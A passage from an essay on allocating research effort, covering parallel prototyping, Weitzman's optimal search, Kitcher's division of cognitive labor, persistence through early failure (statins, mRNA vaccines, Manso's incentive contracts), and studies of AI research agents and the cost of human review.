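Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building only one, because the second often saves the Air Force from completing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best parallel plan. Scherer added the last row, which Nelson had left out. Building prototypes one at a time is the cheapest plan, because the Air Force can stop at the first good design, but it is also the slowest.

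An expert who picked a good design 64 percent of the time could build one prototype and finish as quickly, on average, as the plan with two. She would save $10 million, the cost of the second prototype, so taste is worth little when prototypes are cheap, as Nelson's conditions suggest.

Scherer also simulated projects as darts thrown at a board with 100 hidden payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. The average payoff was $7,032. If each throw costs $8,000, a player with perfect aim makes 19 profitable throws and stops. A player who throws at random should expect to lose money, so a searcher without judgement shouldn't take on projects that cost more than they return on average. Scherer's random players did make a profit at $8,000 a throw, but he noted that they had been lucky.

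### Which option to test first

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) studies the order in which to test options that differ in cost and potential reward. Each option is a closed box with a known cost of opening and known probabilities of different rewards. The searcher opens the boxes one at a time and keeps only the best reward found.

His solution gives each box a reservation value z, found from that box alone. It is the reward at which a searcher who already had it would be indifferent between stopping and opening the box. Without interest or delays,

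cost of opening = expected amount by which the reward exceeds z

where a reward below z counts as exceeding it by zero. The searcher opens the box with the highest z first and stops once she has a reward better than every remaining z.

In Weitzman's example, a company looking for a cheaper production process can develop two candidates, alpha and omega. Alpha costs 15 to develop and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20 and has a 0.2 probability of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. Each process has a reservation price z, the saving the company would need to have already secured for developing that process to just break even. For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z is 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z is 140.

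The company should therefore try omega first, although omega usually fails and alpha is worth far more by itself (62.5 against 28). The company can skip alpha if omega works and develop it if omega fails. The expected gain is 78 when starting with omega and 75 when starting with alpha. In Weitzman's version, which includes interest and development time, the two gains are closer, at 56.3 and 55.9.

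The order depends on fairly fine judgement. If omega's chance of success were below 12 percent instead of 20, alpha should come first. But a company that chose the wrong order would lose only 3, whereas one that had never thought of omega would lose 15.5. In this example, taste matters more for thinking of an option than for ranking it.

*Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) objects that people searching among complex and unfamiliar options often lack clear probabilities to put into Weitzman's rule. Weitzman himself noted that his searcher can't open boxes in parallel, learn about one box from another, or abandon a project halfway. AI research agents do all three.

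### Scientists who choose for themselves

Most scientists choose their own projects, so philosophers have asked how a scientific community should divide its work. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines that the evidence favored the phlogiston theory of burning by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon one day in 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole field changes sides almost at once, and nobody works on the other theory even though it is nearly as likely to be right.

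In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that a community often does better when some of its members work on the less likely theory, and that a desire for credit can lead them to do so. Suppose 20 researchers each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem if they work from the right theory, and no chance otherwise. If one theory has a 51 percent chance of being right and the other 49 percent, putting everyone on the favorite solves the problem 45 percent of the time, while an even split solves it 65 percent of the time. Splitting the effort is a hedge against uncertain judgement, so it helps less when the community has good reason to favor one theory. If the favorite has a 90 percent chance of being right, putting everyone on it succeeds 79 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the even split.

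Copies of one AI model with the same evidence resemble Kitcher's chemists, which is one reason to assign them different directions. But whoever assigns the directions has to know roughly how likely each one is to succeed. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticized Kitcher's model partly for assuming that scientists know each project's chances of success and how many colleagues are working on it.

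Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who learn about competing theories from their own and one another's experiments. In some simulations, the community was more likely to settle on the better theory when its members saw fewer of their colleagues' results. If everyone sees a few unlucky results for the better theory, everyone may drop it, and no one collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Less sharing also made the community slower to agree.

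Other philosophers found that this benefit disappears under many settings of the model, and advise against reducing communication in practice. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, note that methods that keep a community diverse can also delay its agreement on a theory that works. AI agents that share scores face the same trade-off.

Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes the epistemic landscape approach that he and Muldoon proposed. Each point on the landscape represents a way of studying a subject, and its height represents how much that approach would reveal. In their 2009 simulation, "followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, while "mavericks" avoided them. The mavericks explored far more effectively, and adding a few to a group of followers helped the group.

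In 2015, J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson replied that errors in the study had led to its conclusions about dividing labor. They also showed that seeking novelty isn't necessarily the best strategy. The study's simulation is therefore weak evidence for filling a laboratory with mavericks, whether human or AI.

### Tests in AI research agents

Two studies from 2026 measured how much such choices affect AI agents' performance. Choi and colleagues ran AIM, their system for managing research ideas, with and without some of its parts. The task was to speed up a calculation used in language models, and the full system scored 90.5.

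| Change to AIM | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 90.5 |
| No explicit choice between exploring and exploiting | 89.2 |
| Fixed schedule of five rounds with five attempts each | 88.1 |
| No grouping of ideas or ranking by promise | 85.9 |

Grouping and ranking the ideas, the part closest to taste, contributed the most. The adaptive schedule added 2.4 points, and the choice between exploring and exploiting added 1.3. These differences are small and come from a single task, and the ranking could be badly wrong. In one round of another task, choosing data to train a model, an idea ranked first in its group scored 0.119, while one ranked fifth scored 0.377, tying the best result so far. On that task, a competing system that kept refining its programs scored 82.7, against 61.8 for AIM. Choi and colleagues suspect that refining a single recipe works better on this task than trying different ones.

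In *From Search to Research*, Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 tasks that involved building formulas to rank Chinese stocks, and scored the results on later market data. They compared one search of ten rounds with five separate searches of two rounds each, keeping the formula that did best on the earlier data. The five short searches scored 5.0 to 6.4 points higher with all three models tested. This supports using several starting points rather than one, but it doesn't show that agents should stop learning from results, because each short search could still revise its idea once.

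The same study shows that the starting point matters. Working alone for ten rounds, a strong model, GLM-5.3, scored 92.7, and a weaker one, Qwen3.7-Plus, scored 51.1. When GLM-5.3 did the first three rounds and Qwen3.7-Plus the other seven, the score was 76.4. When Qwen3.7-Plus went first, the score was 72.3, even though GLM-5.3 then did seven of the ten rounds. A laboratory that can apply its best judgement to only part of a search may do better to apply it at the beginning.

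## Directions that fail for a long time before they succeed

Successive halving can discard a good direction that has to fail for a long time before it succeeds. Broad searches have the same weakness, because a laboratory that spreads its experiments over many directions can run only a few on each.

### When breadth leaves each direction too little

Suppose a laboratory can run 500 experiments, and 5 percent of directions are good. Each experiment in a good direction has a 10 percent chance of success, and experiments in other directions never succeed. If the laboratory tries 100 directions five times each, about five will be good. Each good direction has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) of at least one success in five experiments, so about two directions will succeed. If the laboratory tries ten directions 50 times each, any good one is almost certain to succeed, but the ten will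 include only 0.5 good directions on average.

Now suppose that the first 20 experiments in any direction can't succeed, because the researchers are still building equipment or learning what goes wrong.

| Plan | Successful directions, no preparation | Successful directions, 20 preparatory experiments each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 directions, 5 experiments each | 2.0 | 0 |
| 20 directions, 25 each | 0.9 | 0.4 |
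| 10 directions, 50 each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 directions, 250 each | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With preparation, the broadest plan goes from best to worst, and the best equal split is about 14 directions with 35 experiments each, which gives 0.56 successes. Successive halving wouldn't help the broad plan either, because a search that started with 64 directions would cut them to four, effectively at random, before any had received 20 experiments.

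Preparation also makes taste more valuable. A researcher whose chosen directions are good 10 percent of the time instead of 5 needs half as many experiments per success, with or without preparation. That saves about 120 experiments per success under the broadest plan without preparation, and about 440 under the best plan with it.

### How much a failure should count

Halac, Kartik and Liu, in *Contracts for Experimentation*, use a model with the same two kinds of project. Let β be the chance that a project is good before any tests, and λ the chance that one attempt succeeds if it is. After n failures in a row, the chance that the project is good is

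β(1 − λ)<sup>n</sup> / (β(1 − λ)<sup>n</sup> + 1 − β)

With β at 5 percent and λ at 10 percent, the chance that the direction is good falls to 3.0 percent after five failures and 0.6 percent after 20. If each experiment costs $1,000 and a success is worth $1 million, another experiment is worthwhile as long as that chance is above 1 percent. A researcher following this rule gives up after 16 failures.

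The formula treats every failure as a fair test of the idea. If the first 20 experiments could not have worked, they provide no evidence about the direction, so its chance of being good is still 5 percent. A researcher who mistook them for fair tests would quit with four preparatory experiments left. One who finished the preparation and then applied the same rule would have earned about $5,000 on average.

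Unfair tests are common in AI research. Implementation errors cut short most of the failed *DeepScientist* trials that experts examined. Wen and colleagues describe a similar problem from the development of Anthropic's parallel agents. A method may score badly because its training became unstable, with the model's parameters changing by far too much at each step. An evolutionary search that uses only the score might then drop the whole direction. An agent that reads the training logs can find the cause, correct the settings and run the method again, sometimes with a strong result. Wen and colleagues didn't test this at full scale. An evolutionary search can also be designed to give extra effort to neglected directions with low scores, as they acknowledge, but it would still have no information about what caused those scores.

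### Statins

Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the body needs to make it. In 1968, Akira Endo, a biochemist at the Japanese company Sankyo, began searching moulds and mushrooms for a substance that blocks this enzyme (*From Fleming to Endo*). He suspected that some moulds block it to stop rival microbes from growing (*Statins—From Fungi to Pharmacy*). Several lines of evidence also connected blood cholesterol with heart disease (Endo, 2010, *A historical perspective on the discovery of statins*).

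In the first year of his search, Akira Endo screened 3,800 fungi and found one promising substance, which lowered cholesterol in rats but damaged the kidneys. His team took another year to find a second, compactin, which was the first statin. They had isolated it by July 1973, after screening more than 6,000 fungi.

Compactin then failed in rats. MDedge reports that Sankyo's biologists added it to the animals' food for seven days and saw no drop in cholesterol. Endo had no hope of persuading them to try it in dogs or monkeys. But he knew that compactin strongly blocked the enzyme in the test tube and that its structure resembled the molecule the enzyme normally acts on. His team found that rats' livers responded to the drug by making much more of the enzyme. Rats also have little of the type of cholesterol that statins lower.

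In early 1976, a Sankyo pathologist who kept laying hens for research agreed to try the drug on them. Their cholesterol fell significantly within a month, and the drug later worked in dogs and monkeys too. According to *Akira Endo: Father of Statins*, it lowered cholesterol by 20 to 40 percent in Japanese patients in 1978 trials, without serious side effects.

However, compactin never became a widely used drug. *Statins: HMG-CoA Reductase Inhibitors as Potential Anticancer Agents* notes that some dogs developed lymphomas at particularly high doses, and *Landscape of Statin as a Cornerstone in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports that development ended because of the cancer risk. By then, the American company Merck had its own program. According to the Lasker Foundation's *Endo, Akira*, Merck obtained samples of compactin, confirmed Endo's results and found a closely related compound,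 lovastatin, in a different fungus. US regulators approved lovastatin in 1987, 19 years after Endo began his search.

Persistence led to successful statins, though compactin, the first candidate, was not one of them. Giving up on statins after the rat test or the tumors in dogs would have been a serious mistake, although it may have been reasonable to give up on compactin itself, given what Sankyo knew.

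### mRNA vaccines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions cells follow to make proteins. An mRNA vaccine delivers instructions for a piece of a virus, so that the body learns to recognize it. *How the leading coronavirus vaccines made it to the finish line*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, recounts that a team there injected mRNA into mice in 1990, and the mice's muscle cells made the protein it coded for. *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* describes this as the first report of mRNA introduced into an animal. The same year, the biochemist Katalin Karikó told a surgeon at the University of Pennsylvania that mRNA therapies would soon make his work obsolete.

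Karikó was right to expect mRNA to matter in medicine but badly wrong to expect it soon. The immune system reacts strongly to foreign RNA because many viruses carry it. In 2005, she and the immunologist Drew Weissman reported that chemically altering one of RNA's building blocks prevents much of this reaction. The first mRNA vaccines reached the public in December 2020, 30 years after the mouse experiment.

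During the 15 years before that 2005 result, a funder could have known that the basic step worked in a living animal and that a specific obstacle stood in the way, but nobody could have known that the obstacle had a simple chemical solution. Some of the delay had nothing to do with the science. The Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, argues that too few researchers knew about critical findings, and that Karikó and Weissman had trouble bringing their discoveries to market.

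Both histories describe directions that eventually worked, so they are poor evidence of how often persistence succeeds. Researchers who spend 15 years on a failed idea rarely become the subject of a history. Wen and colleagues observe that scientists typically publish only their final successes and leave out the promising ideas they tried hard but failed to make work. The published histories would look much the same whether half of such long projects succeeded or only one in 50.

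### Paying people who fail early

Even a researcher who believes in a slow direction may avoid it if an early failure could cost her job. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, analyzed this problem with a model that has two periods. In each, a worker can use a conventional method with a known chance p of success, or a new one with a lower expected chance q. If the new method succeeds in the first period, its expected chance of success in the second rises to p + g, better than the conventional method. If it fails, she goes back to the conventional method. Manso's condition for trying the new method simplifies to

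q ≥ p / (1 + g)

With p at 50 percent and g at 20 points, the new method is worth trying if q is at least 42 percent. Manso adds that the worker should accept a larger early sacrifice if she has more periods left. With ten periods and the same plan, a q of 18 percent would be enough. A team should also accept a larger sacrifice from at least one member, because everyone can use whatever she discovers. The same applies to a group of AI agents that share their results.

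Manso then asks how an employer should pay a worker when the employer can't see which method she is using. Rewarding early success discourages exploration, because the conventional method is more likely to succeed early. The best contract for exploration rewards success in the second period, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is risky enough, the contract may even reward the first failure, since failing is then good evidence that the worker tried it. The employer also has to commit to the contract in advance, because a series of short contracts costs more and sometimes can't get the worker to explore at all.

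In Manso's model, the threat of firing discourages laziness but also pushes the worker toward the conventional method. Manso cites a laboratory experiment he ran with Florian Ederer, in which people innovated more when their pay did not penalize early failure and rewarded later success.

The model supports being patient with people more than with ideas, because its worker drops the new method after a single failure. The contract only ensures that she is willing to try it.

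In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for this effect in biologists' careers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds scientists rather than projects, usually for at least five years, and tolerates early failure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects, with shorter review cycles and goals set in advance. Because HHMI picks outstanding people, the researchers compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. They then measured how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

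"Incentives and Creativity" estimates that an appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator raised a scientist's number of articles by 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI investigators also published 35 percent more articles that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. You would expect both increases if these scientists took greater risks. But HHMI also gives its investigators generous funding and a lot of freedom, and it may have spotted promise that the prizes and publication records used for comparison didn't capture, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure.

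### AI agents that had to stay with a direction

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested a rule that forces AI agents to persist. Their system, Station, runs six agents for 300 rounds. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. In one task, the agents had to find out whether a trained program that plays a box-pushing puzzle makes internal plans. Du and Chung withheld a published paper that had already investigated this, divided its main results into 11 findings, and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

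A supervisor agent made the others commit to a direction for at least 60 rounds and refused almost every request to switch sooner. It had instructions to reject a switch even after negative results, unless the direction was impossible to continue, and not to suggest directions of its own. Every 50 rounds, each agent also had to review its work from the viewpoint of an outside human expert. One review prompt used the example of Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for years before the field recognized their value. Another had the agent consider whether it was stuck on a futile approach.

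With both mechanisms, the agents recovered 75.8 percent of the findings on average, compared with 57.9 percent without them, a difference of about two findings out of 11. The difference was especially large for findings that built on earlier ones, such as using the program's internal signals of a plan to change what it did next. Without the mechanisms, agents more often kept looking for such signals without going on to use them.

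Each figure is an average of only three runs. Du and Chung also removed both mechanisms together, so either one could be responsible. The reviews sometimes improved a direction instead of just prolonging it. One agent had been studying how the program keeps track of walls, which has little to do with planning. After a review, it applied the same method to the movable boxes.

The mechanisms also increased persistence only modestly, from an average of 55.5 rounds per project to 67.0. The agents had recovered 72.4 percent of the findings by round 100, so the remaining 200 rounds added little. The experiment supports finishing a line of work before leaving it, but it has little bearing on whether to continue after years of failure.

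Commitment can also lock agents into a poor direction. An author of the original paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings, and scored 75 percent of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought the proposals focused too much on minor details. Holding agents to proposals like these for 60 rounds uses up experiments that could have tested better directions.

### Telling a slow success from a failure

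When compactin and mRNA looked least promising, the basic mechanism of each had already worked in a simpler setting, a specific obstacle could explain the failure, and researchers could test whether removing or avoiding that obstacle helped. A score would not have captured any of this. For example, a ranking based on cholesterol in rats would have placed compactin level with a substance that did nothing.

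However, a determined advocate can find an excuse for any failure. Someone with a useless drug could also have said that rats were the wrong animal. Endo's case was different because his explanation led to a test that could have proved him wrong. If the hens' cholesterol hadn't fallen either, the case for continuing would have been much weaker.

A fixed rule can't make that distinction, but it takes little effort to apply and prevents directions from being dropped after a few unlucky results. However, someone has to set the minimum length. In the example with 500 experiments, a minimum of 35 per direction works well but a minimum of 15 wastes every experiment, and the first 15 results wouldn't show which was needed. Someone has to estimate the preparation time from experience with similar problems. Funding for persistence leaves that estimate to the researcher, who knows more about the work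 but also has more reason to be optimistic.

Judgement probably works best when someone can find and test the cause of a failure, and a minimum commitment to the direction is a reasonable safeguard when no one can. A laboratory with cheap agents can use both by giving most directions a short trial and guaranteeing a long one to the few with the best reasons behind them.

Research by AI agents may eventually provide better evidence about how long to persist with a failing direction. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record every negative result and dead end by default. With enough of these records, a laboratory could count how many directions succeeded after 20 or 50 failures, and how many never did.

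## Choosing among results that have no agreed score

To count how many directions succeed, someone has to define success. Outcome-gradable problems have an agreed automatic measure of it, and so did most of the searches that worked well. Much research has no such measure, and the case for breadth is weakest there.

If nothing ranks the results automatically, a person has to decide which ones matter. In open-ended work, a result is usually a reason to do more research rather than a final answer, so that person must also judge what to pursue next before anyone knows how it will turn out. This judgment is research taste, and exploring more directions in parallel increases the need for it.

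### How people check different kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people can evaluate it. Some work has an agreed number that should go up or down, such as the speed of a program. Ordinary empirical science has no single number, but people can check its claims with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and long-range forecasting, experiments and formal proofs are little help in checking claims. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions.

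Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating everything except conceptual research. Scientists have a decent record of telling good work from bad in fields such as physics and biology. Companies that want AI to do this work also have a commercial reason to work out how to evaluate it. People have a worse record of judging work in philosophy and forecasting.

This may be too generous to ordinary science, because checking an idea that an AI proposes is often much easier than checking whether it has missed one. Suppose two methods of measuring how long a drug stays active consistently give different results, one hour and ten hours, when the experiments are repeated. Someone has to suspect that one method measures something else, such as how quickly the drug leaves the blood. A new experiment can test this idea if an AI suggests it, but there is no obvious experiment to run if the AI reports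 that the analysis looks fine.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program can often verify a candidate as soon as a model produces it, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik expects scientists to choose which experiments to pursue while AI tracks how each result bears on each hypothesis.

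AI agents are not yet good at making that choice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave them the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked for the next step. It graded each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to do so. The laboratory's decision was not necessarily the best one, so some of the unmet criteria may reflect reasonable disagreement.

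Even in mathematics, a proof checker certifies only that a proof is valid. In October, OpenAI released 372 groups of papers on questions that mathematicians had already judged worth asking, but a proof checker can't rank those groups by importance. A mathematician who spent an hour on each group would need more than nine working weeks.

### Two open-ended research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither question came with a score to improve. The first was what structure a language model's personas have and how far developers can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

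For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credit for renting chips. An author of the original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper on the conference's six-point scale. The scores were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of chip-hours of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the graders. They also produced a few interesting minor findings. For example, training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent working on personas found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. But neither agent made substantial progress on its main question.

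The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human researchers started with, so a lack of good ideas doesn't explain the failure. The agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them when the tests failed. Because they started with their most ambitious hypothesis and worked down, they ended up with their weakest. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

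Breadth might have helped with this weakness. If a separate agent had handled each hypothesis, one poor test would have been less likely to end the most ambitious line of work. But the graders would then have had several papers to read instead of one, and Kirgis and colleagues report that this kind of grading takes an expert days.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also covered only two questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have released stronger models since, so the study is better evidence about what open-ended research requires than about what the latest agents can do.

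### How well models judge proposals

If AI models could judge research as well as experts do, a laboratory could let them read all the extra candidates. Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark to test whether models can do this for AI safety proposals. It uses 92 clear-cut pairs of proposals, on which researchers agreed 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance with so few pairs. No other model did clearly better than guessing.

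Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave proposals too much credit for answering the original prompt closely, even when instructed not to. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48 to 60 percent but did not consistently help the other models.

These percentages allow a rough comparison between better judgement and more candidates. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution, a scorer with validity ρ puts two random candidates in the right order with probability

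½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 77 percent then corresponds to a validity of 0.75, and 60 percent to 0.31. By the earlier formula for noisy selection, an expert choosing from ten proposals would pick one about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the model choosing from 1,000 would pick one only 1.0 above. Both validities are probably too high, since the benchmark leaves out pairs that are hard to separate, and they measure agreement with other researchers rather than success.

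### Running every proposal

A laboratory whose experiments take little time and compute can judge results instead of proposals. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) did this with six AI models and seven recent papers on language processing. Each model proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of agents. The model predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to run. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, with up to 45 minutes on one chip for each.

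AI judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. An agent's top choice matched the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better guide than the first experiment the agent wrote down. When rankings are that weak and each run is this small, it makes sense to run every experiment.

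The experiments still needed judging afterwards because their pass marks were a poor guide to what they had shown. In four cases, agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Reviewers read all four results as support for the idea, but one counted as a failure because its agent had required a difference of 8 percentage points, while the other three agents had required 5. Across the study, about half of the sound experiments that missed their mark still gave informative evidence.

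Every judge and reviewer in the study was an AI model. Human researchers might have found far fewer than 194 of the experiments worthwhile, or picked different ones.

### Nearly 2,000 agents on brain-cell data

OpenAI ran a much broader search in October 2026 with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. The data covered more than 7.7 million mouse brain cells and the effects of disrupting 1,947 genes linked to disease. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing*, 1,946 agents compared these effects with the scientific literature in 32 minutes. The companies estimate that one person would need months to a year, but they didn't time anyone.

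The agents produced possible explanations for scientists to test. One lead began with the observation that disrupting a gene called Dctn1 made genes involved in producing cholesterol more active. This might connect cholesterol transport to the death of brain cells. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes the system as helping scientists identify promising leads, so people seem to have decided which ones to follow. People still usually make such decisions. Kanke cites an assessment in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

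To test whether the extra agents improved the project's reports, biologists compared 20 pairs of reports, one from the parallel system and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. Of 60 judgments, 45 favored the parallel system, 10 favored the single agent and 5 were ties. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) reports that the biologists considered novelty, supporting evidence, priority for follow-up and confidence. They judged how promising the explanations looked, and no laboratory experiment has yet shown whether the explanations are right.

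If each of the 1,947 genes yielded one lead and a biologist spent ten minutes reading each lead, the reading would take about 325 hours, roughly 600 times as long as the analysis. The laboratory work would come after that.

### What human review costs

The TASTE study gives a better basis for estimating how long review takes. Four researchers assessed each proposal. Each researcher spent 90 minutes reviewing 15 proposals alone and another 60 minutes discussing them in a pair, so each proposal took 40 researcher-minutes in total. A finished paper takes much longer to review, and the table uses an assumed two days of an expert's time for each.

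| Candidates | Reviewing proposals | Reviewing finished papers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 hours | 20 days |
| 100 | 67 hours | 200 days |
| 1,000 | 667 hours | 2,000 days |

At $100 an hour, reviewing one proposal this way costs about $67. In Kanke's study, an agent working alone spent about $3 to come up with each experiment. If a laboratory reviewed Kanke's proposals as carefully as Baig and colleagues reviewed theirs, making the agents free would cut the combined cost by only 4 percent.

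Judging each candidate takes no less work as the number of candidates grows, and judging the finalists takes more. If quality is normally distributed, the best two of ten candidates differ by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the best two of 100 by 0.36. Telling the top two of 100 apart with the same reliability therefore takes more than twice as many independent opinions.

A weak AI judge can still save a lot of this work. With a validity of 0.31, it could cut 1,000 proposals to the 100 it scored highest, which would be about half a standard deviation better on average than the full set. Researchers would have 67 hours of reading instead of 667. They would lose some excellent proposals, and if the judge consistently underrates some kind of idea, they might never see proposals of that kind.

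### Ways to need less human judgement

A laboratory can look for an automatic proxy for quality and check it against careful human assessment of a sample. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the flaws that human experts later found most damaging, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing direction. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the reviewer recognizes quality or rejects everything. Giving it some good human papers to review would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

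Another approach is to collect several opinions and make use of the disagreements. In the TASTE study, discussion combined with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement with outside researchers from 53 to 68 percent. Neither step clearly helped alone, and the filter left only 65 of the 353 comparisons. A benchmark can leave out the hard cases, but a laboratory still has to decide what to do about them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also received conflicting opinions from several outside AI reviewers, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient.

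Downstream success is a stronger test than opinion. A laboratory can wait to see whether a method works in a larger project, or whether other researchers build on a finding. The outcome can differ from what experts expected. Kanke describes work by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out. This evidence takes time to arrive, though, and some work never produces a clear result. A company can eventually learn from sales whether customers value a new model, but nothing comparable shows whether research meant to prevent a future disaster was worthwhile.

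Finally, developers could train AI judges on outcomes instead of opinions. Kanke lists two projects that ran every candidate idea and learned from the results, and one of them used the results to train a model that scores hypotheses. There seems to be room for improvement. In Kanke's own data, the agents' forecasts were more accurate than assuming the average success rate, but no more accurate than those of a copy of the same model that had done none of the agents' reading or searching.

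Training on outcomes should work best in ordinary empirical science, where a laboratory can run thousands of small experiments and record what happened. A judge trained this way learns to predict results, which would let the laboratory skip many hopeless experiments. But to learn which results matter, it would also need examples that someone had already labelled as important. In conceptual research there may be no outcomes to train on, and the labels would be the expert opinions that the judge was supposed to replace.
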